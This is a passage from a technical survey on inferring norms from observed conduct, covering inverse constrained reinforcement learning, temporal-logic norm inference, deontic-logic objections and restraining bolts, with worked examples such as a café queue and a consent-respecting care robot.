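Inverse constrained reinforcement learning simultaneously adjusts the agent's policy, the penalty for each forbidden step, and the weight λ on that penalty. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) showed that a simpler procedure is equivalent for a broad class of constraints. The weight is redundant if the learner can scale the penalty freely, because the agent responds only to the product of the two. The learner can then keep the known reward and use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer a single correction to it. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a project page about the same work, reports that this did as well as or better than the more complicated methods on simulated robots. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*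 (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also examines whether a classic reward-inference algorithm can solve the problem if the reward includes the constraint.

The equivalence weakens the claim that constraint inference succeeds because it represents norms as constraints. Much of its advantage comes from knowing what the demonstrators want apart from the norm, and IRL benefits from the same information. Whether the robot learns a penalty or a ban still matters when it moves to a new environment. In the café with slower service, a robot with the penalty it had inferred at home started pushing in, while a robot with a ban would have stayed in line.

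### Several goals and one prohibition

Comparing demonstrators with different goals can help separate a norm from a preference. A driver in a hurry and a driver out for the scenery want different things, but both stop at red lights. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a method that searches for one constraint to fit demonstrations of several tasks, given the reward for each task.

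Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer the rewards as well. Their program receives a mixture of paths that are not labeled by demonstrator. It estimates how likely each path is to come from each type of demonstrator, infers a reward for each type, and then forbids an unvisited cell if doing so makes all the paths together sufficiently more likely. It repeats these steps several times. The user must set the number of types in advance.

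They tested it on small grids with grass, rocks and water. One type of demonstrator preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter the water. From 20 paths, ten from each type, the program recovered the forbidden cells with a mean squared error of 0.027, which on a grid of 25 cells amounts to less than one wrong cell on average. Two earlier methods, based on maximum likelihood and inverse constrained reinforcement learning, had errors of 0.25 and 0.36, respectively.

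The comparison does not show that having several goals made the difference. When Shah and colleagues set the program to assume a single type of demonstrator, its error over 50 runs was still only 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two types. This gap is small, given that results varied by more than 0.03 from run to run. The test also gave both types a dislike of water on top of the ban, so they would have tended to avoid water anyway. This makes it a poor test of whether the program can distinguish a prohibition from an aversion.

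The program also forbade some ordinary cells that neither type had any reason to visit. Its threshold for adding a prohibition affects how often this happens, and Shah and colleagues cite a range of 0.01 to 2 from earlier work. In Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, a threshold of 0.01 would forbid an unseen act that the model predicts in just over 1 percent of paths, while a threshold of 2 would forbid it only if the model predicted it in more than 86 percent. The designer's choice of threshold therefore determines much of what the learner will count as a norm.

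### Looking for better options that nobody took

A demonstration reveals most about a prohibition when it runs right up against it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a program that seeks out such demonstrations. It picks a start and a goal so that the best path between them should touch the boundary of the forbidden region where its estimate of the boundary is least certain, then requests a demonstration. In simulations and with a robot arm, it learned the boundary more accurately than a program that picked starts and goals at random. The method assumes that the demonstrator's preferences among movements are known, for instance that she prefers smooth, short ones.

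The same approach could work for queueing if an experimenter made the wait longer and watched who stayed in line. For theft or violence, the experimenter would have to give people stronger reasons to commit the act.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (October 2026) use a computer to generate the temptations, the higher-earning actions that a demonstrator passed up. Their method rests on a strict version of the argument from forgone gains. Suppose a demonstrator has found the best allowed path. If a different series of actions, followed by the best allowed continuation, would have earned more, then at least one action in that series must break a constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator's path would not have been the best one allowed.

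The program first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then randomly changes short stretches of the demonstrators' actions and predicts the results. If a changed version would have received more reward, the program treats it as an example of forbidden conduct and trains a neural network on it. This doesn't require the learner or anyone else to break the constraint, whereas most rival methods need either practice in the environment or data from agents that may have broken the rules.

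In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the forbidden region that the program inferred with the real one. They divided the area the two regions share by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The program averaged 0.707, while the best rival averaged 0.425 even though it had extra data that could include violations. On five tasks with simulated robots, the program reduced violations by 34.6 to 96.8 percent compared with the same rival. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot whose reward for moving forward conflicted directly with its speed limit. Some robots still broke their constraints often, including a walking robot that did so in about 74 of every 1,000 steps.

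All these results use the true reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a neural network's approximation, violations rose on all five tasks, to about two to six times their previous level. Training the network to match both the reward's value and how it changes with small movements made the increase smaller. Both versions of the network learned from the true rewards, which someone who sees only people's conduct does not have.

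## Inferring norms as formulas of temporal logic

Constraint inference usually requires a known reward, and its prohibitions can depend on earlier events only if the state records them. Norm inference searches instead for a logical formula that states the norm. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) gives an algorithm that does this without a reward function. The algorithm needs the states, actions, transition probabilities and a list of basic facts, called propositions, that are true or false in each state.

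### A language for sequences of states

The formulas belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL combines propositions with the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds four operators that refer to time.

| Formula | When it holds |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step |
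| F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| p U q | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that |

p and q can themselves be formulas, so the operators can be nested. GF clean means the room is clean again and again, while FG clean means it stays clean from some point on.

Three moral norms show what the language can express:

- "Never push in" becomes G ¬push.
- "Repay what you borrow" becomes G(borrow → F repay).
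- "Once consent is withdrawn, give no care until it is given again" becomes G(withdrawn → ((¬X care) U given)).

In the last formula, as in the simulated consent experiment, "care" is true in a state if the robot gave care in the previous step, so X care means that the robot gives care now.

The translations are inexact. The borrowing formula sets no deadline, so no finite record can show that somebody broke it. It also doesn't require a separate repayment for each loan, so a customer who borrows twice and then repays once satisfies it. The consent formula is too strict, because "until" in LTL requires the awaited event to happen eventually. If the patient withdraws consent and never gives it again, the formula is false even if the robot leaves her alone. This made no difference in the experiment, where the patient always eventually signals consent again. A hospital would want to add "or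 never give care again", which turns the part after the arrow into ((¬X care) U given) ∨ G ¬X care.

Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, notes that LTL has no operators meaning "must" and therefore can't support complex reasoning about duties. A formula only separates the sequences that comply with it from those that don't, and the designer decides to treat compliance as an obligation.

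### How a formula supplies its own memory

A program can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. At each step the automaton reads which propositions are true and moves to its next state. The automaton for the formula about pushing in needs two states, "unbroken" and "broken", and never leaves "broken". The one for the weaker consent formula needs three states, "no ban in force", "ban in force" and "broken". Withdrawing consent starts a ban, renewing consent ends it, and giving care during a ban moves the automaton to "broken".

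Some formulas, such as GF clean, depend on the whole infinite future, so the automaton also needs a rule for accepting infinite sequences. Kasenberg and Scheutz use deterministic Rabin automata, whose rule is a list of pairs of sets of states. The automaton accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits states in the first set only finitely often and states in the second infinitely often. The norm against pushing in needs only one pair, with "broken" in the first set and "unbroken" in the second.

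The planner then combines the automaton with the MDP to form a larger MDP. As with reward machines, each state of the larger MDP pairs an original state with an automaton state. The care robot's six states become 18, and when the robot faces a silent patient, the state now records whether a ban is in force. The planner finds the regions of the larger MDP where the agent can stay forever while meeting the acceptance rule, then computes the policy most likely to reach one of them.

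This is state augmentation, but nobody has to choose in advance which facts about the past to record. Each candidate formula determines what its automaton tracks. The automaton for the consent norm, for example, tracks only whether a ban is in force. A learner can therefore test a norm about consent and a norm about debts on the same record of conduct. However, each candidate requires a new and larger MDP, and in the worst case the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

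### Measuring how badly conduct breaks a formula

A learner that only checked whether the demonstrators satisfied a formula would be too crude. Under "the room is always clean", a room that is dirty for a minute and a room that is never clean both count as violations. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore defined a violation cost, the discounted number of time steps that an observer must ignore for the formula to hold:

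Viol(τ) = min Σ γᵗ,

where the sum runs over the ignored steps t. The minimum is over all sets of steps whose removal leaves a sequence that satisfies the formula.

Take the consent formula, a discount factor of 0.9 and the following sequence, after which the robot complies.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | silent | withdraws consent | silent | silent | silent | gives consent |
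| Care | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Ignoring the three steps with unwanted care gives a total of 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or 2.195. Ignoring only step 1, when the patient withdrew consent, also removes the violation and gives 0.9. The violation cost is the lower total, 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if the robot had carried on for hours. Kasenberg and colleagues intended the measure to make long violations worse than short ones. It does so for pushing in, where the observer has to ignore every step that contains an offense. For consent, the lowest total comes from ignoring the patient's objection.

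To score a policy, the program gives the agent an extra choice at every step. The automaton can move as usual, or the agent can suspend it, which leaves it where it was and costs 1. If the agent follows policy π, the expected cost from original state s and automaton state q is

V(s, q) = Σ π(a|s, q) Σ T(s′|s, a) min{1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, q′)},

where the sums run over actions a and next states s′, and q′ is the automaton state that would follow on reading s′. Pairs from which the agent can no longer satisfy the formula receive the maximum cost, 1/(1 − γ).

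A low violation cost alone is a poor reason to accept a formula, since a formula that is always true has a violation cost of zero for every agent. The program therefore subtracts the violation cost of an agent that acts at random from that of the demonstrators. The best formulas, which the demonstrators satisfy and a random agent would often violate, have strongly negative scores.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried two ways of scoring the demonstrators. Scoring by outcomes uses only the states they reached and assumes random behavior after the record ends. Scoring by actions collects the actions they chose in each pair of original state and automaton state, then computes the expected cost of a policy that picks at random among those actions. If the record has no actions for a pair, the policy picks at random among all available actions.

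The algorithm also favors short formulas, measuring length by the number of symbols. It returns every formula that no other candidate beats on both length and fit. The designer has to choose among them, because the algorithm doesn't specify how much fit to give up for a shorter formula.

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, so the program uses a genetic search. It starts with a population of 100 formulas, each stored as a tree. It swaps branches between trees, changes some of their symbols, and keeps the candidates that do best on fit and length. After 50 generations it has scored roughly 5,000 formulas. In the tests, Kasenberg and Scheutz required every formula to begin with G and repeated each search 20 times.

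### Two tests of the 2017 algorithm

The smaller test had two states, good and bad. Only trying could lead to the good state, and it did so one time in 100. The demonstrator's norm was G good ("always good"), so it tried at every step of three ten-step demonstrations but hardly ever succeeded.

When the program scored by outcomes, most searches returned only a contradiction, "always false". The true formula appeared in two of the 20 searches. Both formulas have two symbols and received the same score, so the criteria gave no reason to prefer the true one. When the program scored by actions, all 20 searches returned G good, because constant attempts counted even though they failed. Scoring by actions helps in learning norms, since people who do their best to keep a promise sometimes fail through bad luck.

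Five of those searches also returned G(good ∨ X good), which requires the good state only every other step. This formula is longer than the true one, at five symbols, but it fit better, with a score of −0.94 compared with −0.46. A designer who cared more about fit than length would have picked the wrong norm.

The larger test had 77 states and a vacuum cleaner with a small battery. The norm was G((X vacuum) U clean), which means the vacuum cleaner must keep vacuuming until the room is clean. None of the 20 searches returned this formula, and all of them returned G clean and GF clean, under both ways of scoring. The genetic search generated the true formula, but GF clean was shorter and fitted slightly better, at −75.16 against −75.11 when scored by actions (lower is better).

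Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas arguably describe the conduct better, since they lead to identical behavior. The behavior is identical in this simulation because dirt disappears only if the robot vacuums it up. In a house where someone else might clean the floor, a robot following GF clean could leave the work to them, which the original norm would not allow. The room was never clean during the demonstrations, which ended with one of the five units of dirt left, so the program inferred the goal from the robot's progress toward it.

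A search on this problem took about nine hours and nine minutes, or 6.6 seconds per formula, when formulas were scored by actions. Even the two-state problem took about six minutes. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the approach is certainly intractable for much larger problems.

They also concede that a reward function could express the norm in both tests, and that IRL could easily recover those rewards, probably faster. The tests were meant to show that norm inference could work, and they do show that for one very short formula. But the tests provide no evidence that it can find norms that depend on history, and that ability was the reason for preferring it to IRL.

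### Demonstrators who follow no norm

Kasenberg and colleagues later tested norm inference on a demonstrator that only maximizes reward. In each of 50 trials, every cell of a 4 by 4 grid received a random reward. The demonstrator followed the best policy for 30 sequences of 30 steps, and one move in five went in a wrong direction. The learner had one proposition for each cell. It inferred a set of formulas from the demonstrations, planned to satisfy each of them, and collected whatever reward resulted.

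In many cases the learner earned nearly as much as the demonstrator, although Kasenberg and colleagues give no overall figure. The task suits LTL fairly well, because the best policy on such a grid is often to head for a valuable cell and stay near it, which a short formula can describe.

They defend the approach with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which is to predict a thing's behavior by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to protect its queen, and her prediction can be right whether or not the computer wants anything. Similarly, a learner might predict a demonstrator's behavior well by assuming a norm that doesn't exist.

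This is a good defense of norm inference as a way to predict conduct, which Hart's observer at the traffic lights could also do. But if a learner finds a formula even for an agent without norms, finding one is not evidence of a norm.

### Norms that conflict

People often have two obligations that they can't both meet. In standard logics of obligation, such a conflict implies that everything is obligatory, a result known as normative explosion. A planner that maximizes the probability of satisfying all its norms has no basis for choosing between policies if that probability is zero whatever it does.

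*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) handles conflicts between norms by giving each norm a weight. At every step the agent decides separately whether to keep or suspend each norm, and suspending one incurs a penalty equal to its weight. The agent follows the policy with the lowest expected discounted penalty. The paper tests this method on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four norms.

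| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will dry up by itself in three steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or 2.97, and the penalty for vacuuming is 200. The robot cleans the other room while it waits.

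In another scenario, there is broken glass on the floor, and a person in the next room has a 12.5 percent chance of walking in at each step. Leaving the glass for even one step adds a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125, or 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the telephone. It needs one step to reach them, and there is an 80 percent chance that the call will still be going on by then. Interrupting therefore carries a penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The total of 103.96 is below 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

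That decision depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. With a factor of 0.999, the penalty for a permanently dirty floor would total 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether later wrongs should count for less. The method also requires rapidly increasing computation as norms are added, because each one doubles the number of combined choices at every step. Four norms multiply the robot's actions by 16, and 20 norms by about a million.

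The designers set the weights in these scenarios. Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* presents an algorithm that infers weights from conduct when the norms are already known. As Kasenberg explains, the program constructs the demonstrator's observed policy in the larger MDP, which tracks the automata of all the norms. It uses relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare this policy with the one that would minimize the weighted violation cost. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the two policies are as close as possible.

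Conduct reveals the weights only when norms conflict. A robot that vacuums up the glass shows that it gives more weight to injury than to damage, but it would do the same whether the weight on injury were 40,000 or 400,000. The two inference algorithms also remained separate. The 2017 search returns alternative formulas from which the designer should choose one, and Kasenberg left inferring several norms and their weights together to future work.

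### Other ways to choose a formula

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, criticize the 2017 algorithm for its running time, which is heavy even with two states and two actions. Their own method applies the maximum entropy principle to formulas. It needs only two numbers for each candidate: the share p of demonstrations that satisfy it, and the probability r that random actions would satisfy it. With n demonstrations, and provided that p is at least r, the candidate's probability is approximately proportional to

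exp(n [p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))]).

If p is below r, the method rules the candidate out, on the assumption that a demonstrator does at least as well as chance.

Suppose five demonstrations all satisfy two formulas, and random actions satisfy the first formula 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. The expression equals 2⁵, or 32, for the first formula and 100⁵, or 10 billion, for the second. If one demonstration broke the second formula, the value for that formula would fall to about 8 million, still far above 32. The method therefore tolerates lapses, unlike Scobee and Sastry's constraint inference.

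But it always favors the strictest formula that the demonstrations satisfy. With no limit on the candidates, it would end up with Scheutz and Little's strict default, so the result depends heavily on which formulas the designer lists as candidates.

In the main test, a robot on a grid already knew that it had to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it not to recharge while wet. The program picked the right formula from 930 candidates in about 95 seconds. Under this formula, a robot that has been in water may be at a charging tile only if it has since stood on a drying tile and stayed out of water after that. The test therefore covers a norm that depends on history, which the 2017 tests did not. The robot could add the new rule to the old ones simply by joining them with "and".

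Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues contrast this with a reward that maximum entropy IRL learned for the charging task. The robot moved safely under that reward until they removed one charging tile, after which the path with the highest discounted reward led through the lava. Their own method covers only properties that an observer can check within a fixed number of steps, which excludes the obligation to repay a debt that has no deadline.

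Ankit Shah and colleagues proposed in 2018 to restrict the candidate formulas much further, to combinations of three templates: something always holds, something eventually happens, and one thing happens before another. Their program gives each formula a starting probability and updates it with every demonstration, so a designer can see how uncertain the learner still is. On a task of setting a dinner table, the inferred formulas were more than 90 percent similar to the true ones. Templates make the search manageable, but a norm that fits none of them, such as the one about consent, cannot be learned from any number of demonstrations.

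All these methods treat some form of random behavior as the alternative to following the norm, which means they can't distinguish norms from ordinary goals. A shopper who walks straight to the baskets looks nothing like a random walker, so "eventually reach the baskets" scores well even though no norm requires it.

Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson used a more demanding comparison. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the formula while keeping some quantity low, such as the length of the path, though perhaps not as low as possible. If a candidate formula allows a path where that quantity is much lower than it was on the demonstrator's path, the candidate is probably too permissive, and the program searches for a formula that rules the alternative path out. This applies the argument from forgone gains to a formula instead of a list of forbidden states, and it again requires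 knowing roughly what the demonstrator was trying to minimize.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* presents another hybrid method, which alternates IRL with a program that induces logical rules from examples. The method extracted compact sets of rules from observed trajectories in a traffic simulator and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. A reinforcement learner given the rules before training learned faster and did not break them while exploring.

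### What current methods can handle

Most recent work on learning temporal formulas supplements conduct with examples of what not to do. These help a great deal because a formula that permits everything fits every good example. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) uses both good and bad policies. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for errors in the recordings. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) lets the learner put questions to a teacher.

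| Study | What the learner receives | Size and time |
|---|---|---|
| Roy, Pote and colleagues | Complete policies, labeled good or bad | A slippery 8 by 8 grid with three propositions, up to 24 seconds for the hardest pair of tasks |
| Fahim and colleagues | Good and bad sequences with some facts recorded wrongly | Short formulas with two or three propositions, up to 73 seconds |
| Roy and Huang | Labels for sequences that the learner chooses | Formulas of up to seven symbols with two or three propositions, about 8 seconds for the longest |

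Roy, Pote and colleagues deal with chance by attaching a probability to each formula. Their program compared policies that avoided holes in the ice with policies that didn't, and inferred that a good policy stays out of the holes with a probability above 0.76. This suits a world in which even a careful agent sometimes slips. Someone who watches only well-behaved people has only good examples to learn from, and Roy, Pote and colleagues leave that case to future work.

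Recording errors are harder to deal with. In one test by Fahim and colleagues, the true rule was that air conditioning must come on at the next step whenever a room is hot and occupied. In three of four trials, the program instead returned the rule that air conditioning runs only in occupied rooms, which bans cooling empty rooms without requiring that hot, occupied ones be cooled.

Roy and Huang have the strongest results. Their learner keeps a list of all formulas up to a given length that fit the labels so far. It picks two that classify some sequence differently, and the teacher labels that sequence as acceptable or not. Either label eliminates one of the two. When the learner compared all remaining candidates, it identified all 36 target formulas, after an average of 16 labels where any sequence was possible and 12.5 in simulated environments. It sorted through as many as 5.1 million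 candidates.

The teacher was a program that never made a mistake, and the learner knew the length of the target formula to within one symbol. In the simulated environments, "identified" means only that the learner found a formula that agrees with the target on every sequence that can occur there. In a taxi simulation, the learner can't distinguish "eventually deliver the passenger" from "pick up the passenger and then deliver her", because a taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up.

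Norms about consent are at the edge of this range. The ban on care after a withdrawal has seven symbols by Roy and Huang's count, the same as their longest targets. The full norm in the care robot experiment, which also requires care after consent, has 14. Raising the limit from eight symbols to nine increased the number of candidates from about 5 million to 31 million, and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. If the number kept growing at that rate, a limit of 14 would produce a few hundred billion candidates.

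A genetic search doesn't have to list every candidate formula, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right one. An observer of conduct also has no teacher to ask. Kasenberg and colleagues did not report trying to infer the full consent norm with their own algorithm. They wrote that it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time in practice.

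## Whether temporal logic escapes the difficulties of rewards

Norm inference searches among formulas, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches among rewards, but both infer from conduct alone. Many formulas fit the same conduct, just as many rewards do.

### Two formulas that fit one record

Suppose nobody in the café's records ever faced an emergency. The customers' conduct then fits two formulas:

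- G ¬push: nobody ever pushes in.
- G(push → emergency): nobody pushes in except in an emergency.

As long as "emergency" is false at every step, exactly the same histories satisfy G ¬push (never push) and the formula with an exception for emergencies. But when a robot has to fetch a defibrillator, G ¬push still requires it to wait in line, while the formula with the exception permits it to push ahead.

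Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm favors short formulas, so it would rank G ¬push higher, which has three symbols instead of four. The method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues would also rank G ¬push higher if emergencies can occur in its model, because random actions satisfy the stricter formula less often. Neither ranking is based on anything a customer did.

A short formula can also be too lenient. Take a ward where every patient who withdrew consent gave it again at the next step. The records fit the norm "once consent is withdrawn, give no care until it is given again", but they also fit the shorter formula

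G(withdrawn → ¬X care),

which bans care for a single step. A robot that learned the shorter formula would pause for one step and then treat a patient who was still refusing.

Three propositions can be true or false in eight combinations at each step, which gives more than a billion possible histories of ten steps. A norm classifies every history as allowed or forbidden, but a record of a thousand histories can show the classification of at most a thousand. The learner's built-in preferences determine the rest, and if it prefers short formulas, the result depends on which propositions the designer chose. If they include "unexcused push", the rule with the exception becomes G ¬unexcused, which is as short as the strict rule.

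As with rewards, an observer who sees what customers do in an emergency can reject one of the two formulas, but the observer has to know to watch for emergencies.

### Violation cost as a reward

Minimizing violation cost, Kasenberg and Scheutz's discounted count of ignored steps, amounts to maximizing a reward on a larger state space. Their scoring method already adds the formula's automaton to the state and lets the agent suspend it for a step. If each suspension brings a reward of −1 and everything else brings 0, the agent's return is

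−Σ γᵗ, summed over the suspended steps t,

which is the violation cost with the sign reversed. An agent that can no longer satisfy the formula receives −1 at every later step, which adds up to the maximum cost.

Obligations without a deadline need an extra rule. A borrower who puts off repayment forever never reaches a step at which repayment has become impossible, so these rewards alone would not penalize her.

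The equivalence means that potential shaping and the other ambiguities of rewards carry over to the larger state space. It also means that norms and rewards differ partly in how learners search for them. Norm inference tries out a different memory with each candidate formula, which IRL with a fixed state cannot do. Learners that infer reward machines also vary the memory, and they can represent some rules that LTL cannot. For example, a nurse may have to check a patient on every second round and be free to use her judgment on the others. No LTL formula that uses only the proposition "checked" can express this rule, but a reward machine with two nodes can.

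Temporal logic formulas are easier to read than reward functions. A hospital's ethics committee could discuss "no care until consent is given again", but would find it hard to discuss a table of rewards for the care robot's 18 combined states. Reading a formula correctly still takes some training, as the overly strict "until" in the consent norm showed.

The formula G ¬push applies in any café, whatever its layout, and a reward of −1 for "push" carries over just as well. Formulas seem to generalize better because they use propositions, but a designer can use propositions to define rewards too.

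Writing a norm as a formula also does not make it absolute. If a planner subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward for a task, a large enough gain on the task outweighs a violation. To prevent this, the planner must minimize violations first and consider the task only when choosing among the policies that violate the norm least. A designer could give an inferred moral reward the same priority over the task.

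### A privacy act in temporal logic

Logicians who study obligation and permission have a more basic objection. Their field, deontic logic, has operators for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden", which LTL lacks. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that LTL may be unsuitable for real norms because it describes what happens, while norms define what is legal. A description is false if the system's behavior contradicts it, but a norm remains in force when somebody breaks it, and the law may provide a way to make up for the violation.

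His example is a fictional privacy act, modeled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before anyone accesses it is a defense.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The table shows how the act treats a company that has no court order.

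| What the company does | Status |
|---|---|
| Collects nothing | Compliant |
| Collects personal information, then destroys it unread | Weakly compliant, since it has made up for a violation |
| Collects personal information and keeps it | In violation |
| Collects medical information | In violation, whatever else it does |

Governatori translated the act into LTL in what he considered the natural way. He used G for prohibitions and F for permissions, because a permission is the absence of a prohibition and F p is equivalent to ¬G ¬p. He also added an operator for making up for a violation. He translated Section 3 into two formulas. Under the first, if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information. Under the second, if it ever collects personal information, it also collects medical information at some point.

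Suppose the company collects both kinds of information at once, without a court order, and then destroys the personal information unread. This history satisfies all of Governatori's formulas, yet collecting the medical information was illegal. He put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed that it was illegal.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation. "You may collect it" does not mean "you will collect it at some point". They wrote one LTL formula for each status, and the formula for violations is

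F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed))).

The formula is true of any history in which the company, without a court order, collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. It correctly classifies Governatori's case as a violation.

Governatori had conceded that his example defeats only one translation. But he thought such formulas were useless because people have to work out which histories are legal before they can write the formulas. That is a fair complaint about checking software against a statute. A program that infers formulas from conduct is supposed to work out which histories are legal by itself, but conduct doesn't show a distinction that the statute makes. If companies often collect personal information and destroy it unread, an observer cannot tell whether they are making up for a violation or following a permitted procedure. A fine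 and a fee differ in a similar way, and people judge the two payments differently.

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) proves that no formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) can represent an obligation in the way a deontic operator does. Suppose some formula O means "p is obligatory" and is true of exactly the histories that comply. Then ¬O means "p is not obligatory". Nobody can violate the absence of an obligation, so ¬O must be true of every history. But O is true of any history that complies with the obligation, so both O and ¬O would be true of that history, which is a contradiction.

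Despite the proof, linear temporal logic (LTL) can still describe which histories comply with a norm, and norm inference requires only this. But dividing histories into compliant and non-compliant ones does not fully capture some norms.

### Duties that begin with a violation

Some duties apply only to people who have already broken another norm. In a standard example from deontic logic, you must not kill, but if you do, you must kill gently. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives a milder example from driving. Drivers should keep 10 meters from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind is closer, a driver should slow down to leave more space in front.

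Neufeld and colleagues showed that a single compliance formula can't give effect to both norms in such a pair. If the formula requires full compliance, the duty to kill gently has no effect, because an agent that never kills never triggers it. If the formula also accepts histories in which the agent makes up for its violations, the general ban on killing has no effect, because an agent that kills gently counts as compliant.

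They illustrated the problem with a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore in a forest and sells them at a market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape. A "pacifist" merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it must hand over its goods. The only way out of its home area leads through a dangerous area, so under the formula for full compliance, the merchant can never leave home. Under the weaker formula, its most profitable route goes through a second dangerous area that it could have avoided. The researchers worked out these routes by hand because software for enforcing the formulas was still under development.

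A merchant behaved as intended with a normative supervisor, a program that receives the norms as rules in a deontic logic and facts about the current state. At each step the supervisor proves which actions comply and lets the agent choose only among those. If no action complies, it allows the least bad ones. The merchant can therefore leave home, and the duty to hand over its goods applies once it is in danger. The supervisor has to run a theorem prover while the agent acts, and it does not plan ahead to avoid situations where every option is bad.

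### Permissions that override a prohibition

A permission can create an exception to a prohibition, as a court order does in the privacy act. In the merchant's forest, a norm forbids cutting wood, but a permission allows it if the merchant isn't carrying any. LTL can express the result by building the exception into the ban:

G((at tree ∧ carrying wood) → ¬cut).

This works, but the designer has to find and rewrite every formula that a new permission affects. The supervisor's logic is defeasible, meaning that a rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it, so the designer can add the permission as a separate rule that takes priority over the ban.

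A learner can express permissions more easily than it can infer them from conduct. People reveal a permission only when they use it, and they may have no reason to. A shopper who never returns a purchase behaves the same whether or not the shop allows returns.

### Restraining bolts

In its original version, a restraining bolt gives an agent extra reward whenever the agent's history satisfies a temporal logic formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that this can fail for conditional norms, because an agent complies with "if you are at a tree, don't cut it" by staying away from trees.

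In one worked example, a merchant moves around a small map with a tree, a rock and a dangerous area. It earns 50 points for extracting wood or ore, 100 for delivering each item to the market, and r for every step at which it is not breaking the ban on cutting wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, no value of r produces the intended behavior. If r is 103 or less, the merchant cuts the wood anyway. If r is 60 or more, it stays among the bandits, failing to escape 15 times in order to keep collecting r.

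Their version instead penalizes violations. Each norm has a formula that describes how an agent breaks it, and a separate penalty. The pacifist merchant's penalty was 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods during an attack. The merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which the simulation forced it to enter, and avoided the second. Because the penalties are separate, an agent that has already broken one norm still has a reason to obey the other. Permissions work similarly. Cutting wood carried a penalty of 100, but a bonus of 100 canceled it if the merchant had no wood, and the merchant cut wood exactly once.

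So the remedy for the weakness of a single formula was a reward function with several parts. Its numbers determine how the agent responds once the formulas establish that a violation has occurred.

In the 2024 experiments the researchers set these numbers by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) used multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. They let the designer rank the norms instead, and an algorithm then computes the smallest penalties that make the agent respect the ranking. They proved that when the norms don't conflict, a policy that is optimal for every norm at once minimizes the discounted number of violations of each.

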